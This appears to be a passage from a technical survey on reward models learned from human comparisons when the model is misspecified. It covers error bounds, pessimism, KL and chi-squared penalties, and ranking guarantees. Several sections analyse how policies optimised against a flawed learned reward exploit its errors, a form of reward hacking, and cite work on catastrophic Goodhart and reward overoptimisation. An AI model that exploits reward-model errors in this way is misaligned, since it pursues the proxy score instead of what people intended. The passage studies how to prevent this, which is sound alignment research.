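The bound on model error also holds for nonlinear classes. If some member of a class is within ε of the true reward, the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of its choice probabilities from the true ones is at most (2ε)²/8 = ε²/2. Maximum likelihood minimises this divergence, so its limit satisfies the same bound. By Pinsker's inequality, the root-mean-square error in the limit's choice probabilities is at most ε/2. If M bounds both the true and the fitted reward gaps, dividing by κ shows that the error in the fitted gaps is at most ε/(2κ). For a neural network, it remains to determine how small ε can be and how much data a network large enough to achieve that ε requires.

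Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, answer it for fully connected networks. They split the excess loss of the fitted network into two parts:

- The approximation error is the excess loss of the best network in the class, which falls as the network gets larger. If the true reward has s bounded derivatives in an input with m coordinates, the bound on this error shrinks as (network size)^(−2s/m), where size combines width and depth.
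- The stochastic error comes from having a finite sample, and its bound grows with the number of parameters.

Keeping the width fixed and letting the depth grow as N^(m/(2m+4s)) for N comparisons balances the two. Up to logarithmic factors, the mean squared error of the fitted reward is then of order

N^(−s/(m+2s)).

The bound has no fixed ε because the network grows with the dataset. But for an input with m = 10 coordinates and smoothness s = 2, the exponent is −1/7, so halving the mean squared error takes 128 times as many comparisons. With 4,096 coordinates and the same smoothness, it takes more than 2^2000 times as many. The theorem therefore guarantees little for language models unless the reward depends on far fewer dimensions than the input has. The proof also treats excess loss as proportional to the approximation error, although near the optimum excess loss is proportional to the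 square of that error, so a sharper analysis might improve the rate.

Luo and colleagues next bound the loss of the greedy policy by the mean squared error raised to the power 1/(3 − 2α). The number α, between 0 and 1, is higher when annotators are less often close to evenly split between the best response and another. When α is near 1, small errors in the reward seldom change the chosen response. Without a condition on near-even splits, α is 0 and the exponent is 1/3. A direct argument improves this to ½ without any such condition. The greedy policy's loss at a prompt is at most the difference between the reward's errors on two responses, so the average loss is at most √2 times the root-mean-square error. The exponent from Luo and colleagues is better than ½ only if α is above ½.

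The result assumes that the learner knows the link function, which need not be logistic, and that the true reward is bounded and smooth. It also assumes that annotators choose between responses from a fixed, finite set, and that the comparison counts connect all of these responses well enough. These conditions on the responses are the hardest to satisfy for a language model, because its possible responses are practically unlimited. They also mean that annotators have compared every response the policy could pick, so the bound has no separate coverage coefficient for the policy.

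In a simulation with ten input coordinates, two responses and 16,384 training comparisons, Luo and colleagues varied the network's width from 4 to 4,096 and its depth from 3 to 13. As the networks grew, the greedy policy's loss fell and then rose, as expected from the trade-off. Many different sizes gave a loss close to the minimum, so a practitioner may not need to know how smooth the reward is to choose a reasonable network.

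### Which factors are unavoidable

In the five-response example, no estimator can guarantee a small loss. Suppose the true reward in a second world is exactly linear with weights (0.2, 0.6). Annotators' choice probabilities are the same in both worlds, but the best response is a3 in the first and a4 in the second, by a margin of 0.4 in each case. Any learner, even one given the bound ε ≤ 0.04, must therefore lose at least 0.2 in one of the two worlds. If the compared pairs lie closer together, the ratio of loss to ε grows in proportion to Λ. The multiplier is therefore due to missing information in the data as well as to the behaviour of maximum likelihood.

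A better choice of comparisons may not remove this factor entirely. In linear bandits, where a learner picks actions and observes their rewards, a factor of about √d remains in the worst case. The key construction goes back to *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019), and *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) gives a short version. It uses the fact that d dimensions can hold exponentially many unit vectors whose pairwise inner products are at most ε in absolute value. Suppose k responses have these vectors as features, and one hidden response has reward 1 while the rest have reward 0. If the weights equal the hidden response's features, the linear reward is 1 for that response and within ε of zero for all others. The linear class is therefore accurate to within ε, but the learner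 has to try about half of the responses, on average, to find the good one.

Rescaling the construction shows that, with d = 4,096 features, a learner may have to examine about 10⁵⁵ responses to guarantee a loss below 2ε, and about 390 million to guarantee a loss below 5ε. Lattimore and colleagues also prove that about 35,000 well-chosen responses are always enough to guarantee a bound of 2ε(1 + √(2d)), which is 183ε here.

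Their upper bound uses the same steps as the derivation for comparisons. Least squares turns an error of ε in the observed rewards into an error of at most ε‖φ‖_{S⁻¹} at a response with features φ, where S is now the average of φφᵀ over the observed responses. With the best selection of responses, the largest such norm is √d. In the offline bound, the coverage coefficient Λ takes the place of √d, and it can be much larger because nobody chose the recorded pairs to make it small.

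The lower bound also holds for learning from comparisons. The bandit learner receives exact rewards and could use them to simulate any number of Bradley-Terry choices between the responses it has examined, so a learner that receives only comparisons cannot need fewer distinct responses. Average prediction error is less sensitive to misspecification. Lattimore and colleagues note that if the test and training responses come from the same distribution, least squares has a mean squared error of order d/n + ε², with no factor of d on ε². The √d appears in the bound on policy value because a policy selects the response with the highest predicted reward instead of a typical one.

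Whether a better estimator can help depends on how coverage is defined. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) studies regression where any input is at most C times as likely under the test distribution as under the training distribution. Suppose C = 100 and one predictor is off by ε = 0.05 everywhere. Another is exact on 99% of the training data and off by just under 0.5 on the remaining 1%, where all the test data lie. The second has a slightly lower training error, so least squares picks it even with unlimited data, and its test error is nearly √C = 10 times the first predictor's.

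Amortila and colleagues avoid this with disagreement-based regression, which compares each pair of candidates only on inputs where their predictions differ by at least 3ε. In the example, those inputs are the 1% where the second predictor is badly wrong, so the method favors the first. With enough data, the mean squared test error is at most 17ε², whatever C is. The method appears computationally intractable for large classes, and the theorem covers numerical labels with squared error, not choices.

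It also requires the training data to include every kind of input that occurs at test time. If coverage holds only in feature space, as it does for Λ, earlier lower bounds imply that a multiplier is unavoidable in the worst case. The five-response example has only feature-space coverage, because annotators never compared a3 or a4 with anything.

The bandit literature also relates the model error ε to the difference in reward between the best response and the next best. According to *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023), once ε exceeds roughly that difference divided by √d, there are problems that no algorithm can learn efficiently. For 4,096 features and a difference of 0.5, the threshold is about 0.01, up to logarithmic factors and constants. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) shows that even one action whose reward doesn't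 fit the linear model can keep an algorithm's average loss from ever going to zero. Such a problem exists for every algorithm that has the optimal guarantee on linear problems.

All of these are worst cases, and some large errors are harmless. Liu, Yin and Wang (*No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, 2023) allow the model error at each action to grow in proportion to how far that action falls short of the best one. Under this condition, a standard bandit algorithm learns almost as well as it would with a correct model. Banerjee and Gopalan (*Bad Values but Good Behavior*) identify problems in which standard algorithms succeed even with arbitrarily large model error.

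Unlike an offline learner, these algorithms can test their predictions and correct the ones that are wrong. In the five-response example, the weights (0.6, 0.2) are exactly right for a3 and a4, and their errors on a1 and a2 are less than 8% of the gap between each response's reward and the best reward. A bandit learner that tried a4, expecting a reward of 0.6, would observe 0.2 and could correct its weights. The offline learner never observes a4's reward and keeps choosing a4.

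## Whether pessimism still protects when the model is wrong

Pessimism still protects the learner when the model is wrong, as long as its allowance for error is always at least as large as the model error. The standard algorithms shrink this allowance as data accumulate, so with enough comparisons they become as vulnerable to model error as a greedy learner. Keeping the allowance large enough restores a guarantee, but this requires a bound on the model error, and the learner stays cautious no matter how many comparisons it has.

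### Why the confidence set fails

The guarantee for the pessimistic algorithm of Zhu and colleagues requires the algorithm's confidence set to contain the true weights. If the linear class has approximation error ε, the natural substitute for the true weights is θ_ε, whose rewards are within ε of the true ones. The confidence set is centered on an estimate that converges to θ†, which can lie as far as ε/(2κ) from θ_ε. The set's radius ρ, of order (1/κ)√(d/n), shrinks to zero as n grows, so the set eventually excludes θ_ε unless θ† equals θ_ε.

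With unit constants, ρ falls to ε/(2κ) at n = 4d/ε², the sample size at which model error begins to exceed sampling error in the earlier bound. For 100 features and ε = 0.05, that is 160,000 comparisons. The curvature constant κ cancels, so a wide range of reward gaps doesn't increase this sample size.

To see what happens beyond it, let Λ̂ = ‖φ_π̂ − v‖_{S⁻¹} be the coverage coefficient of the learned policy. The estimate can be as far as ρ + ε/(2κ) from θ_ε, but the penalty allows only for ρ. Repeating the three-bracket proof with θ_ε in place of the true weights gives

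SubOpt(π̂) ≤ (2ρ + ε/(2κ))·Λ + (ε/(2κ))·Λ̂ + 2ε.

When the model is correct, ε is zero and only the best policy's coverage matters. The learned policy's coverage also matters if the model is wrong, and nothing in the algorithm keeps Λ̂ small once ρ has shrunk.

A small example shows the change. Annotators follow Bradley-Terry and compare b1 with b0 and b2 with b0 equally often.

| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward |
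|---|---|---|---|
| b0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| b1 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b2 | (0, 0.1) | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| b3 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.6 |

The weights (0.5, 0) are off by 0.06 on b2 and exact elsewhere, so ε is at most 0.06. Maximum likelihood converges to (0.5, 0.6), which fits both compared pairs perfectly and overrates b3 by 0.6. With v = 0, the worst-case values are about 0.5 − 1.4ρ for b1 and 0.6 − 14.1ρ for b3.

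The pessimistic learner therefore prefers b1, the best response, as long as ρ is above 0.008. Below that, it switches to b3 and loses 0.5. If M = 1 and the constants are 1, the set excludes (0.5, 0) after about 29,000 comparisons, but the learner switches to b3 only after about 840,000, so the policy gets worse if labeling continues past that point.

### Enlarging the radius

The repair is to use the radius ρ′ = ρ + ε/(2κ), so that the set contains θ_ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The three-bracket proof then works with θ_ε in place of the true weights: the first bracket is at most 2ρ′Λ, and the other two are again at most zero. Replacing the true reward with θ_ε adds at most 2ε, which gives

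SubOpt(π̂) ≤ 2ρΛ + (ε/κ)·Λ + 2ε.

The bound again does not depend on the learned policy's coverage. In the example, the radius now never falls below 0.15, so b3 has a negative worst-case value, and the learner always picks b1 once it has enough data.

The same steps work with any policy in place of π⋆. If v is the average feature vector of a reference policy, that policy has coverage coefficient zero, and the learned policy is at most 2ε worse than the reference. This bound does not depend on κ and requires no coverage condition, so it is the most robust guarantee available here.

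The first drawback is that the learner has to know ε. If b3 had a reward of 0.6, the linear class would be exactly right and b3 would be the best response, but annotators would make the same choices on the compared pairs. A learner with the enlarged radius would still pick b1 and lose 0.1. No rule that chooses the radius from these comparisons can be right in both cases.

Bandit methods have the same requirement. *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2021) widens its confidence bounds to allow for ε, which it takes as an input, and leaves open how to adapt when ε is unknown. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) adds √d times a known error bound to its radius, and argues that an unknown error is equivalent to having no linear structure. Guessing ε too high only makes the method more cautious. If the guess is too low, the shortfall divided by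 2κ is multiplied by Λ̂.

The second drawback is permanent caution. With M = 2 and ε = 0.05, the radius never falls below 0.24. A response's fitted advantage over v is at most 2, so the learner never accepts a response with a coverage coefficient above 8.4. For the learner to accept a response that differs from v by one unit of a single feature, uncorrelated with the others, at least 1.4% of the compared pairs must differ in that feature, however many comparisons there are.

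### Likelihood-based sets for general classes

FREEHAND, the algorithm of Zhan and colleagues, keeps every reward whose log-likelihood is within a margin ζ of the maximum, where ζ is a constant times log(N/δ) and N measures the size of the reward class. If a reward in the class is within ε of the true reward, its average divergence from the true choice probabilities is at most ε²/2 per comparison. Over n comparisons, its expected log-likelihood can therefore fall below the true reward's by up to nε²/2. A margin of 2 log N is too small to cover a shortfall of that size once n exceeds about 4 log(N)/ε², which is the earlier threshold with log N in place of d.

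A margin that grows with the dataset solves the problem. Three quantities determine how large it must be:

- The expected shortfall of r_ε is at most nε²/2.
- Random variation adds at most nε²/2 + log(1/δ), by Hoeffding's inequality, because r_ε changes the log-odds of any choice by at most 2ε.
- The best-fitting member of the class can beat the true probabilities by at most 2 log(N/δ), by the likelihood inequality used for correct models.

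The margin ζ = nε² + 3 log(N/δ) therefore keeps r_ε in the set with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The same inequality bounds how inaccurate the other rewards in the set can be on the data. The loss relative to a target policy is then at most a constant times

(coverage coefficient / κ) · ( √(log(N/δ)/n) + ε ), plus 2ε.

The coverage coefficient here compares candidate rewards with r_ε instead of the true reward. It is zero for the reference distribution, so the learned policy is again at most 2ε worse than the reference. Zhan and colleagues say that searching the set is computationally hard in general and suggest replacing the margin with a penalty term in practice.

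### Responses that the data rarely contain

Pessimism removes the learned policy's coverage from the bound but leaves ε multiplied by the best policy's coverage. Amortila and colleagues call this misspecification amplification. Their regression example showed that least squares can multiply the root-mean-square error by nearly √C when some inputs are C times as likely at test time as in training. They also prove that least squares does no worse than this, up to a constant factor and sampling error.

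Logistic loss on pairs has the same weakness. Suppose annotators are evenly split on every pair. One candidate reward is off by 0.1 in every gap, while another is exact on 99% of the pairs and off by 1 on the rest. Their average divergences are 0.00125 and 0.00120, so maximum likelihood converges to the second. If the policy's responses all resemble the remaining 1%, the relevant error is 1 instead of 0.1, which is √C = 10 times larger.

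*The Coverage Principle* (2025) constructs a choice between two language models, one of which is uniformly close to the truth in log-probability. At every sample size, maximum likelihood, which minimizes log loss, has at least a ¼ chance of picking the other, which has worse coverage. *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression* (2026) shows that minimizing log loss can do badly even without a change of distribution. If the better of two models has an average error of 1 percentage point, minimizing log loss can still converge to one with an average error of 5 percentage points.

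The remedy of Amortila and colleagues, disagreement-based regression, chooses the predictor f that minimises the largest advantage any rival g has over it:

min over f, max over g, of the average of 1{ |f − g| ≥ τ } · [ (f − y)² − (g − y)² ].

The indicator restricts each contest to inputs where f and g differ by at least τ = 3ε. If g is the predictor that is within ε of the truth everywhere, then f is further from the truth than g wherever they differ by more than 2ε, which includes all of these inputs. Small gains elsewhere therefore cannot offset a bad predictor's large errors, as they can under least squares.

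We can apply the theorem of Amortila and colleagues to choices without changing the loss. We code each label as 1 or 0 and let f be the choice probability that a candidate reward implies. An error of ε in the rewards changes these probabilities by at most ε/2, so the theorem's bound of 17ε² becomes 17ε²/4. With unlimited data, the root-mean-square error is then at most 2.1ε in the probabilities and 2.1ε/κ in the reward gaps. A greedy policy on the learned reward loses at most 4.1ε/κ, regardless of C.

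The central step also works with logistic loss if the filter keeps pairs on which the two reward gaps differ by at least (2 + 1/√κ)ε. On those pairs, any candidate diverges more from the true probabilities than r_ε does. On the pairs filtered out, gap errors are at most (4 + 1/√κ)ε. This is about 7ε when M = 2, compared with about 20ε from the conversion above. A full theorem would still need a bound on the sampling error.

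Disagreement-based regression requires broader data coverage than pessimism does. C must account for the pairs formed by the learned policy as well as by the best one, and it multiplies the sampling term. In their application to offline reinforcement learning, Amortila and colleagues assume that the data cover every policy the learner might output. The loss from model error then falls from order ε√C to order ε. The learner can also choose τ from the data with nearly the same guarantee, so it does not need to know ε. This is possible because every kind of test input appears in training, whereas b3 in the example above never does.

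The assumption that some predictor in the class is accurate everywhere is also essential. If the best predictor in the class is accurate only on average over the training data, its errors may all lie in the region the policy visits, and a learner restricted to the class cannot avoid them.

### Low training error with high regret

The results so far bound the loss for particular estimators. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) instead consider every reward model that reaches a given accuracy on the training distribution. They call a training distribution safe if optimising any such model gives low regret, which is suboptimality rescaled from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

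Their first result sounds reassuring. If the training distribution gives every response a positive probability, it is safe once the required training error is small enough. For a single prompt, the error, as a share of the reward range, has to be below

(probability of the rarest response) × (allowed regret) / √2.

If the rarest response has a probability of one in a million and the allowed regret is 0.1, the error in the learned reward must be below 7 × 10⁻⁸. Fluri and colleagues show that this condition is tight up to a factor of √2. A wrong model makes the condition harder to meet, because more comparisons cannot push the error below that of the reward the estimate converges to.

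For a fixed tolerance, the results are negative. A distribution is unsafe if some bad policy uses only responses whose total probability in training is below the tolerance, because a reward model can heavily overrate those responses while barely raising its average error. If there are enough bad policies, no two of which share a response, every distribution is unsafe. At a tolerance of 1%, a hundred such policies are enough, because no distribution can put more than 1% of its probability on each policy's responses. Fluri and colleagues argue that this is realistic for chatbots, which can give a harmful answer in many styles, for example with a cat emoji in place of every space.

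These are worst-case results that treat training as a black box. One bad reward model makes a distribution unsafe, no matter how unlikely training is to produce that model. The results do not establish how often this happens in practice.

### Penalties towards a reference policy

Language-model training usually relies on a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty instead of an explicit confidence set. Fluri and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail too. If every prompt has a bad response that the reference policy produces rarely enough, a reward model with accurate choice probabilities can still lead to a KL-penalised policy with high regret.

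For example, suppose the reference policy produces a certain response once in a million draws. Its true reward is −1 and its fitted reward is 1, while all other responses have true and fitted rewards of 0. Over pairs drawn from the reference policy, the root-mean-square error of the reward gaps is about 0.003. With a penalty weight of β = 0.05, the best penalised policy gives the bad response a probability of 99.8%, because the fitted reward multiplies that response's odds by e^(1/β), or about 485 million.

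In general, the loss relative to the reference policy under a KL penalty is at most

β log E[ e^(error/β) ],

where the average is over the reference policy and the error is the amount by which the fitted reward overrates a response, shifted to average zero. The exponential gives great weight to rare, large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the extreme case. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies obtain arbitrarily high fitted reward with no more true utility than the base model. If it is light-tailed, weakening the penalty can yield arbitrarily high utility. The reward models they measured were consistent with light tails. That is encouraging, but the error in the example above is bounded, so light tails alone do not prevent a large loss at a given β.

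Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose a chi-squared penalty, which grows much faster as the policy concentrates on rare responses. Up to constants, it is β·C_π, where

C_π = average of π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) over responses from π.

C_π is 1 for the reference policy and 1/q for a policy that always gives a response that the reference policy gives with probability q. In the example, the penalised policy makes the bad response only about eleven times as likely as it was, raising its probability to roughly one in 90,000.

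This penalty matches the way reward error carries over to a new policy. If e is the root-mean-square error of the fitted gaps on pairs drawn from the reference policy, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the average error for a policy π by e√C_π. The loss relative to any target policy with coefficient C⋆ is then at most

e√C⋆ + βC⋆ + ( e√C_π̂ − βC_π̂ ) ≤ e√C⋆ + βC⋆ + e²/(4β).

The learned policy's coefficient drops out because the penalty grows faster than the error. Huang and colleagues assume Bradley-Terry and realizability, so e shrinks as 1/√n. Choosing β to shrink at the same rate gives a loss of order √(C⋆/n).

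The inequality does not require realizability, so e can also include model error, which contributes at most ε/(2κ). The best choice is then β = e/(2√C⋆), which gives a bound of 2e√C⋆. Doubling or halving the best β raises the bound by only an eighth. But if β continues to shrink as 1/√n, the term e²/(4β) grows with the dataset, and the protection fails as it does with a shrinking radius. The bound's weakness is that C⋆ can be very large, because it ignores similarities between responses. For example, a target response with a reference probability of one in a million has √C⋆ = 1,000.

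Huang and colleagues also give a version, χPO, that needs no separate reward model. It replaces log(π/π_ref) in the DPO loss with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). Its guarantee requires the policy class to contain the best penalised policy, so DPO's projection error returns if the class is too restricted to include that policy.

### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* puts the caution into the reward model, so that the policy needs no penalty. Its method, PET, starts from an ordinary fitted reward and fine-tunes it to minimise

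(score of a policy that exploits the reward − score of a reference policy) + β × prediction loss on the recorded choices.

The exploiting policy draws up to 128 responses from a base model and keeps the one with the highest score. Fine-tuning lowers the scores of responses selected this way, unless the recorded choices support them. This is a practical method similar to FREEHAND, with the weight β in place of the margin ζ.

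The paper's theorem assumes that the reward class contains the true reward and that β grows as the square root of the number of comparisons. If the model is wrong, the average prediction loss of r_ε can exceed the minimum by ε²/2, so r_ε can incur a penalty of up to βε²/2 in the objective. As β grows, this penalty effectively excludes r_ε. Keeping β near 1/ε would limit the penalty to about ε/2, but this again requires knowing ε.

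In the main experiment, models with a billion parameters learned to summarise Reddit posts. A larger language model judged how often their summaries beat human ones. The table gives these win rates, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

| Reward model | Policy trained with KL penalty | Policy trained without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9) | 7.2% (193) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (12) | 40.8% (114) |

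Without a penalty, optimizing the ordinary reward leads to collapse, but optimizing the pessimistic reward does not. The policy trained on the pessimistic reward also ends up far from the reference policy, so distance alone is a poor measure of risk. However, it outperforms the usual combination of an ordinary reward and a KL penalty by only 0.6 percentage points. χPO reached 39.2% and DPO reached 38.8%.

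The experiment does not separate model error from sampling error, and according to the theory the two should behave differently as the dataset grows. Repeating the comparison at several dataset sizes, with β growing as in the theorem, would test whether the protection fades. A second task, completing film reviews with positive sentiment, suits this test better because the model that labels the pairs also provides the true score. PET scored 98.3 on that task, DPO scored 95.0, and the ordinary reward with a KL penalty scored 91.8, all at a single dataset size.

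## What can be guaranteed about ranking accuracy alone

When the Bradley-Terry model is misspecified, guarantees of policy value have required good coverage, a known bound on the model error, or both. A guarantee of ranking accuracy requires neither, as long as the pairs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Maximum likelihood minimises log-loss (the average negative log-likelihood), and a low log-loss limits how often the fitted reward can order such pairs wrongly. The resulting bound is useful if the model nearly fits, but too loose to guarantee much if it fits badly.

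### From log-loss to ranking error

A fitted reward makes an error when an annotator's choice on a new pair contradicts its ranking. If annotators choose a over b with probability p, the best possible ranker follows the majority and errs with probability min(p, 1−p). Ranking the pair the other way raises the error probability by |2p − 1|. The excess error of a fitted reward is therefore the average of |2p − 1| over all pairs, with zero for pairs it ranks as the majority does.

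On a misordered pair, the fitted probability q is on the wrong side of ½, or exactly at ½, so |2p − 1| is at most 2|p − q|. Pinsker's inequality states that KL(p‖q) is at least 2(p − q)². Combining the two and averaging over pairs gives

excess ranking error ≤ √( 2 × average KL(p‖q) ).

The average divergence is the excess log-loss, which is the log-loss of the fitted reward minus that of the true choice probabilities. None of this assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct or that a true reward exists. But if majority preferences form a cycle, no score can match the best possible ranker.

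With unlimited data, the fitted reward's excess log-loss falls to that of the best member of the class. If that member's excess log-loss is 0.02 nats, the fitted reward may misrank up to 20 percentage points more often than the best possible ranker. A finite sample adds about d_eff/(2n) nats, where d_eff is the effective dimension and n is the number of comparisons. With d_eff = 4,096 and n = 100,000, the bound rises from 20 points to 28.

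The bound is nearly tight when annotators are close to evenly split. Suppose they prefer one response 60% of the time on every pair, and the model gives that response a probability just under 50%. The divergence is 0.0201 nats, and the model misorders every pair, so its error rate is 60% instead of 40%. When annotators mostly agree, the same divergence allows fewer misordered pairs. Misordering a pair on which 90% of annotators agree requires a divergence of at least 0.37 nats on that pair, so an average divergence of 0.02 nats allows this on at most 5.4% of pairs, which adds at most 4.3 points to the error rate.

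If choices follow Bradley-Terry and the class has approximation error ε, the average divergence at the limit is at most ε²/2. The excess ranking error is then at most ε, which is 5 percentage points when ε = 0.05. This bound does not depend on the curvature constant κ or the coverage coefficient Λ, whereas the bound on policy value multiplies ε by Λ/κ.

### The most accurate linear ranker

The conversion compares the fitted reward with the best possible ranker, whereas an agnostic guarantee would compare it with the most accurate ranker in its own class. A reward fitted by maximum likelihood can be far less accurate than that ranker. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) proves that this can happen with any convex loss.

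Their example translates to comparisons with a single feature. In 99% of pairs, the responses differ by 0.005 in the feature, and annotators always choose the one with more of it. In the other 1%, the responses differ by 1, and annotators always choose the one with less. Any positive weight orders 99% of pairs correctly. But the feature difference is 200 times as large in the rare pairs, which gives each of them more influence on the fit, so maximum likelihood converges to a weight of about −1.1, which orders 99% of pairs wrongly. The fitted model's expected log-likelihood per comparison is 0.69 nats below that of the true distribution, so the Pinsker bound exceeds 100% and provides no guarantee.

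Accuracy guarantees improve if most pairs can be ranked correctly by a margin. Suppose feature differences have length at most 1, and some weight vector of length at most B gives all but a share ν of pairs a score gap of at least 1 in the right direction. Ben-David and colleagues show that minimising the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − gap), then gives an error of at most (B + 1)ν. For linear classifiers in general, no convex loss can guarantee an error below (B + 1)ν/2, or below 50% if that is smaller. With ν = 1% and B = 20, the hinge loss guarantees an error of at most 21%, and no convex loss can guarantee less than 10.5%. The same argument gives a guarantee for logistic loss that is weaker by a factor of roughly log(1/(νB)).

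The guarantees also improve when the features are spread out in every direction and have light tails, the setting Ji, Ahn and colleagues (2022) study in *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss*. The table gives their results alongside the worst case above, omitting constants and logarithmic factors; ν is the error rate of the most accurate linear ranker.

| Data and method | Error of the fitted ranker |
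|---|---|
| Any data, logistic loss | Can be close to 100%, however small ν is |
| Spread-out features, logistic loss | Order √ν, which is sometimes unavoidable |
| Spread-out features whose density changes smoothly with direction, logistic loss | Order ν |
| Spread-out features, logistic loss followed by hinge loss | Order ν |

Logistic loss falls short in the second row because it is positive even for correctly ordered pairs, and larger for those near the boundary. If these pairs are distributed unevenly around the boundary, minimizing the loss tilts the fit, though a smooth density limits the tilt.

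The method in the last row removes this penalty. It starts from the logistic fit and then minimises max(0, −gap), which is zero for every correctly ordered pair. Zero weights would also minimise this loss, so the second step requires the weights to have a component of at least 1 along the logistic fit. For an extra error of at most 0.05 with 4,096 features, the method's sample bound is about 1.6 million comparisons, compared with about 650 million for logistic loss alone (again ignoring constants and logarithms).

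These rates describe what happens as ν becomes small. The lower bound in the second row is √ν/(60π), which exceeds ν only if ν is below about 0.003%. In preference data, ordinary disagreement between annotators counts towards ν. If a quarter of choices go against the majority, √ν is 50%, the error rate of a coin flip. For noisy comparisons, the Pinsker bound is usually more informative, because it compares the fitted probabilities with the true ones, so disagreement does not count as error.

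### Classes that barely separate some pairs

*Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) examines when a log-loss close to the best in the class guarantees a low ranking error. Its bounds include a minimizability gap, which is the best average loss that a single member of the class can achieve minus the best average loss when each pair can use a different member. In the earlier three-response example, where the class contains the rewards (α, −α, 0), each pair has some α that fits it perfectly, but no single α fits all three pairs. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the gap is 0.14 nats in log-loss and 15 percentage points in ranking error. If Bradley-Terry holds and the true reward is in the class, the gap in log-loss is zero.

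They consider bounds of the form

(ranking error − best in class + its gap) ≤ Γ( log-loss − best in class + its gap ),

where Γ is a non-decreasing function. If the class can match the choice probability on any single pair, the Pinsker bound has this form, with Γ(t) = √(2t).

Theorem 4.3 shows that no useful Γ exists for some other reward classes. It assumes that the class contains the zero reward, that for any pair of responses some member ranks the first higher and some member ranks the second higher, and that for every tolerance some pair of responses has scores that differ by less than that tolerance under every member. Any Γ that is continuous at zero and valid for all data distributions is then at least 1 everywhere, so the bound allows an excess error of 100%.

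One pair of responses is enough for the proof. Suppose that no reward function in the class separates the two responses by more than 0.01, and that annotators always choose the second. The zero reward ties them, and the paper's convention counts a tie as ranking the first response higher, so the zero reward is always wrong. Its log-loss is 0.6931, and no member of the class can get below 0.6881. The zero reward is therefore within 0.005 nats of the best member, which can have a ranking error of zero. Both minimizability gaps are zero because there is only one pair. If we repeat the argument with pairs that are harder and harder for the class to separate, the difference in log-loss shrinks to zero, but the difference in ranking error stays at 100 percentage points.

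Mohri and Zhong's theorem shows that no single bound on ranking error in terms of the DPO loss holds for all distributions. The proof uses a different distribution for each tolerance, and each distribution consists entirely of a pair that the class can hardly tell apart. Their conclusion that minimising the DPO loss gives no guarantee of a lower ranking error is therefore too strong for any particular dataset. If such pairs make up 5% of a dataset, misordering them adds at most 5 percentage points to the error rate.

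The class is also badly misspecified for the bad distribution, since every member predicts a nearly even split but annotators are unanimous. If the true reward were in the class, annotators would choose the second response at most 50.25% of the time, and misordering the pair would add at most half a percentage point to the error. The Pinsker bound holds whether or not the true reward is in the class, because it uses log-loss relative to the truth rather than to the class.

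The theorem also does not apply to classes whose scores can grow without limit. If the learner may multiply any reward by any positive constant, no pair's scores stay close together under every reward in the class. Mohri and Zhong use this rescaling in their Theorem 5.5 to show that, for a finite set of pairs with unanimous labels that the class can order correctly, driving the logistic loss to zero also drives the ranking error to zero. They describe language models as both satisfying the assumption of Theorem 4.3 and having unbounded scores, but a class that can rescale its scores freely cannot satisfy that assumption. The negative result is most relevant to models with bounded scores, such as linear rewards with a cap on the weights.

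### What a margin adds

Mohri and Zhong propose restoring the guarantee by requiring a margin. In Theorem 5.1, every member of the class must separate every pair by at least γ, and for each pair the class must include members with a gap of exactly γ in each direction. For logistic loss, the excess ranking error is then at most the excess log-loss divided by γ, where both excesses include their minimizability gaps. The condition rules out most neural networks, as Mohri and Zhong acknowledge. If a continuous score ranks a above b for one prompt and b above a for another, its gap must pass through zero somewhere between the two prompts.

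Theorem 6.2 therefore moves the margin into the loss. It replaces Φ(gap) with Φ(gap − γ), where Φ(t) = log(1 + e^−t) and the gap is positive when the fitted order agrees with the label. The bound has an extra term for the difficulty of meeting the margin. Once we cancel the terms that appear on both sides, what remains is

ranking error ≤ (average shifted loss) / Φ(−γ).

This bound holds because a misordered pair has a shifted loss of at least Φ(−γ). The bound is weak when labels are noisy. If annotators split 75 to 25 on every pair, the best possible ranker errs 25% of the time, but the lowest possible value of the bound is 76% with a margin of 1 and approaches 50% as the margin grows.

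The inequality also holds with γ = 0, where the corresponding figure is 81%, so it does not show that a margin is necessary. The one-pair example is still a problem for the shifted loss, because the zero reward's loss is almost as low as the best member's and the extra term in Theorem 6.2 is close to 1.

The practical method, SA-DPO, adds a margin to the DPO loss proportional to the difference in meaning between the two responses. With Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, it correctly ordered 79.0% of clearly different pairs and 73.4% of similar pairs, compared with 76.6% and 71.6% for DPO. With Qwen2.5 7B, its responses beat DPO's in 58.5% of comparisons scored by PairRM, an automated judge. The gains are useful, but a margin could improve training for many reasons, and the experiments do not isolate the effect of the failure described in Theorem 4.3.

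### Order consistency

If only the ranking matters, the link function does not have to be logistic. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) calls a fitted reward order-consistent if it ranks responses as the true reward does. Any increasing transformation of the true reward qualifies. Such a reward would be enough for best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

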